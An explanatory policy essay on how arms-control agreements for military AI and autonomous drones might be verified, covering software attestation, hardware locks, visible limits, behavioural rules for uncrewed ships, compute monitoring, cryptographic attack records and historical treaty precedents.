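Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from success compared with having no deal, and k is the cost of trying. The reward for keeping the deal is r, which the state loses when its cheating is discovered.

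Suppose λ is 10 per cent, G is 40 and k is 1, so the right-hand side is 3. Avoiding an arms race saves the two sides 10 in total. If satellites alone give a 10 per cent chance of detection, even a reward of 10, the entire saving, makes the left-hand side only 1.9, so the state cheats. If inspectors raise the chance to 50 per cent, a reward of about 5.5 is enough to prevent cheating, which leaves 4.5 for the inspecting side. But if the inspectors' discoveries would make attacking worth 6 more than having no deal, the inspecting side does better by attacking than by keeping the deal.

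Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several real negotiations. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had no weapons programme to hide, but outsiders could not be sure of that, and their uncertainty contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for broad arms limits because it feared exposing its weaknesses. Limits on battleships were easier because spies could check them.

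Inspecting military software is especially risky. Someone who reads a drone's targeting program may learn what camouflage would fool it, or find a way to break in. Better sensors don't necessarily help, because information collected to monitor an agreement can also give a military advantage (*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, 2021).

Lamberth and Scharre suggest four approaches: inspecting software, limiting visible features, regulating behaviour and controlling computer chips.

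### Inspecting the software

Inspectors could detect updates by leaving a device on each weapon that reports any change to its software. One way to do this is remote attestation, in which a protected part of the weapon's processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software at startup, signs it with a secret key and sends it to the inspector. The inspector then compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version.

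*Privaros* (2020) describes a prototype that lets a delivery drone prove to an aviation authority, or to the owner of a site it visits, which software it is running. But an army might spend years trying to defeat such a system, which a delivery company has little reason to do. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists known attacks, including resending an old proof and bypassing the checks at start-up.

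Even an alarm that reliably detected software changes could raise false suspicions. Armies update their software for many ordinary reasons, and Lamberth and Scharre warn that a routine improvement just before a conflict might look like a violation.

Building the rule into the hardware would avoid some of these alarms. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with an added processor that could prove how the chip is working or stop it from breaking a rule. Each rival bloc could supply one of two such processors, and the device would lock if their outputs disagreed. They call using these chips in weapons "still quite speculative". Nobody has worked out how to stop an army replacing the chip when a war begins, or how to prove that the chip is properly connected without revealing too much about the weapon.

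Manufacturing would need checks too. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing perhaps one finished device in 1,000 very thoroughly. If a factory secretly included 1,000 rigged devices, the chance of testing at least one would be 63 per cent, but with only 50 it would be about 5 per cent. Such sampling is therefore better at catching a large secret force than a small one.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. It cites the coded locks on nuclear weapons, known as permissive action links, as evidence that a credible lock is feasible. A rival would still need to know that the country with the locked weapons was not building unlocked ones somewhere else.

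*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* proposes a much less intrusive option, in which each government would apply international testing standards to its own weapons. No military secrets would leave the country, but rivals would have to trust the results.

### Limiting what outsiders can see

Negotiators can limit a weapon's size, range or payload instead of its software. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile because outsiders could not easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. A ban on all small armed drones would work the same way.

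In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification. Inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and the attachment points that hold weapons under a wing. But he considers such a ban politically unachievable because about 40 countries already had armed drones when he was writing.

Inspectors have sometimes used physical differences to tell apart weapons that look alike. The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that inspectors distinguished the two by measuring neutrons from their warheads with a detector. No comparable instrument can detect whether a drone's software will wait for approval.

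Visible limits are also hard to apply to civilian equipment. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) expects Chinese manufacturers to produce between 8 and 15 million drones this year. Soldiers can turn many commercial drones into weapons by attaching an explosive, so an inspector who found no armed drones in a warehouse would learn little about how many the army could have a week later.

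### Watching how weapons behave

A rule on behaviour, such as the 2,000-metre distance for uncrewed ships, lets each side keep its software secret. The rule works best when both sides can observe every encounter. A software update can change how a ship behaves, but the rival will see the new behaviour the next time the two ships meet.

Behaviour in a battle is harder to interpret. Kallenborn suggests looking for signs of autonomy, such as drones that react faster than a person could, or hundreds of drones that adapt together to unexpected events. Investigators could also collect wreckage. A drone with no means of receiving commands was probably autonomous, while one without a specialised AI chip probably wasn't.

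Armies could hide much of this evidence by encrypting the drone's data or making the drone destroy itself. Also, in its last few seconds, a jammed drone following a tank that its operator marked may look just like a drone that selected the tank on its own.

A UN report in 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without human control. The head of Turkey's defence industries agreed that Turkish systems could do this but denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 that way. A trustworthy record of the attack might have shown whether a person controlled the drone.

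### Counting chips

The fourth approach focuses on the computers that train AI. The largest models need thousands of specialised chips running for weeks in data centres that other countries can often find. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. This would give both sides warning without stopping either from developing AI. He doubts that a country would accept the agreement if it expected a short lead to become a lasting advantage.

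Researchers have proposed several ways to check such declarations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one in which a developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and an inspector repeats parts of the training to see whether the results match. *If you can't trust then verify* describes the Glass Perimeter, a device still in early development that would copy everything leaving a data centre to a computer owned by the other side.

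This approach suits large models that might plan campaigns or break into networks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that small-scale AI often suffices for narrow military tasks, so the approach is of little use against small drones. Using a trained model also takes far less computing power than training it, and the power needed for training keeps falling. Lamberth and Scharre report that the amount needed to reach a given standard on a well-known image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a task that once took 4,000 chips would take about one after nine years.

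### Proving that a person gave the order

Altmann accepts that inspectors can't prove in advance that a drone is unable to attack on its own. He proposes checking afterwards whether a person ordered each attack:

1. The control station saves the video the operator saw, the commands, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and commander. The drone saves a separate record of what it did and when.
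2. Software converts each record into a short code called a cryptographic hash. Changing even one bit of the record would change the code, but nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. Straight after the attack, the station sends its code to the drone. If the drone has stored that code, it had a working link.
4. An international body collects the codes while the army keeps the full records, so the enemy learns nothing useful about the battle.
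5. Months later, the body asks for the full records of some attacks and recalculates their codes. A match shows that nobody has changed the record in the meantime.

The body would need to examine only a small sample of records. By Ferguson's account, Ukraine hit 180,000 Russian military targets in May 2026. If drones had chosen the target in 1 per cent of those attacks, a random check of 500 records would have more than a 99 per cent chance of including at least one such attack. But this works only if the army records every attack. The body would need wreckage, witnesses or satellite images to find attacks missing from the files.

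Jamming can also leave a gap in the evidence. A drone that explodes on impact can't return with its record, so Altmann would have it transmit its data just before the attack. If jamming has cut the link, the data will not arrive. The control station's records could then prove that an operator had marked a tank, but not that the drone hit that tank.

A record also can't show that the operator thought about the decision. Responsible Statecraft cites a report by 972 Magazine that Israeli officers spent only a few seconds approving each target from Lavender, a system that listed people to attack in Gaza. A secure record would at least show how long each approval took.

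Much of the technology needed is in everyday use, and armed forces already record attacks by remotely piloted drones. But Altmann says the full scheme still needs development and testing, especially for drones that destroy themselves. The delay before inspection is another weakness, because slow detection makes cheating more tempting.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a control that would act before an attack. Force would be possible only if each designated officer's separate system gave permission. An official registry would list each machine's approved software, so the next check would reveal any later change. The paper uses a fictional search-and-rescue drone as its worked example and leaves lethal weapons to a later paper.

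### Three limits compared

How well these methods work depends on the promise they are meant to check.

| Limit | Would rivals agree? | What a rival could see | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in nuclear launch decisions | The United States and China already have | Almost nothing | Software inside command posts |
| No small armed drones that target people | Unlikely during a war | Warheads, attachment points and wreckage | Who or what chose the target, and civilian drones kept for conversion |
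| Safe distances for uncrewed ships | Probably | Nearly every close approach on the surface | How a ship would behave after an update |

The nuclear pledge is the easiest of the three to accept but the hardest to check. No government wants foreign inspectors in its nuclear command posts, where they might learn how to disable its forces. Counting chips wouldn't help, because the Soviet Perimeter system needed only 1980s computers. A coded lock can prove that a weapon needs the right code, but not that a person entered it. A record of authorisation would be of little use after a nuclear war. Washington and Beijing could describe their procedures to each other or demonstrate them in an exercise, but neither could prove that it had no secret automatic system. The pledge therefore depends mainly on each government's wish to keep control.

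How easily rivals could check a limit on small drones depends largely on its wording. If it forbids only drones that choose human targets, investigators have to work out whether a person or the drone chose each target. If it forbids all small armed drones, a single piece of wreckage with a warhead attached may be enough to show a violation, and both sides in a war would have plenty of wreckage to examine. Even the broader ban would be hard to check in peacetime, when an army could store civilian drones and explosives separately.

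Keeping a safe distance is easy to observe and requires little sacrifice, so a promise can be both easy to make and easy to check. Small measurement errors wouldn't matter much. If two radars disagreed by 50 metres about a ship that came within 500 metres of another, both would still show that it had broken a 2,000-metre rule. The same rule would be much harder to apply to underwater drones, which radar can't follow.

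### Three inspections or seven

Governments must also decide how much uncertainty they can accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side would have needed to inspect some suspicious sites in the other's territory. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about how inspections would work and how the treaty should be worded.

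Both numbers, three and seven, were political judgements about how much doubt was acceptable. Daley writes that no scientist had calculated either. Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7 per cent chance. If better instruments reduced the list to ten tremors, the chances would be 30 and 70 per cent. That could help the two sides agree on three inspections, or it could persuade the Americans that seven were now worth insisting on.

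The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them without inspections on the tester's territory. It didn't ban underground tests, which the United States and the Soviet Union continued for decades. For military AI, states could similarly regulate how ships behave but not the software inside them. They would reach an agreement sooner, but some of the most worrying activity might continue out of sight.

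More evidence does not always settle an argument about verification. In 1999 the US Senate rejected a later treaty banning all nuclear tests, partly because senators doubted that anyone could verify it. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published studies of the technical questions in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty.

Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that rivals are more likely to accept intrusive inspection when political change makes them less certain of each other's intentions. If a government is sure that its rival will cheat, it sees no point in a deal. Once it doubts this, a deal may be worth trying, but only with inspectors in case the rival does cheat. The 1987 missile treaty fits this account, since American officials were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

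Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, put more weight on trust combined with a shared sense of danger. They count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. If either explanation is right, better technology alone will not persuade Washington and Beijing to admit each other's inspectors.

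### Is verification nearly impossible?

Ferguson, a technology investor and policy analyst, thinks arms control for AI is unlikely to succeed because "reliable verification is nearly impossible". He argues that governments can hide or falsify software and training data, and that inspections would give spies a way into a country's most sensitive systems. His argument is strong against the proposals he targets, which include a treaty banning lethal AI drones and a pause in AI development, but much weaker against a rule on how close two ships may come.

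States have also kept agreements that had no formal inspections, such as the 1972 missile limits, which the superpowers checked by satellite. Lamberth and Scharre note that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions require countries to be open about destroying their stockpiles but do not require inspections. Nearly 40 per cent of the 128 arms control agreements that Wan and colleagues studied have no system of oversight.

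That last figure shows that states are willing to sign such agreements, but not whether they keep them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify than biology, because software is intangible and changes quickly. The agreements that worked without inspectors mostly covered objects that satellites could photograph or people could find on a battlefield, so they are good precedents for rules on ships and visible weapons but poor ones for promises about how software will behave.

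Detecting every violation is not enough if nobody responds. NIPP (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and goes on honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. A government may hesitate to abandon an entire treaty over one suspicious drone, but it could respond more easily to a breach of a narrow rule, for example by refusing to keep its own ships at the agreed distance until the other side complied.
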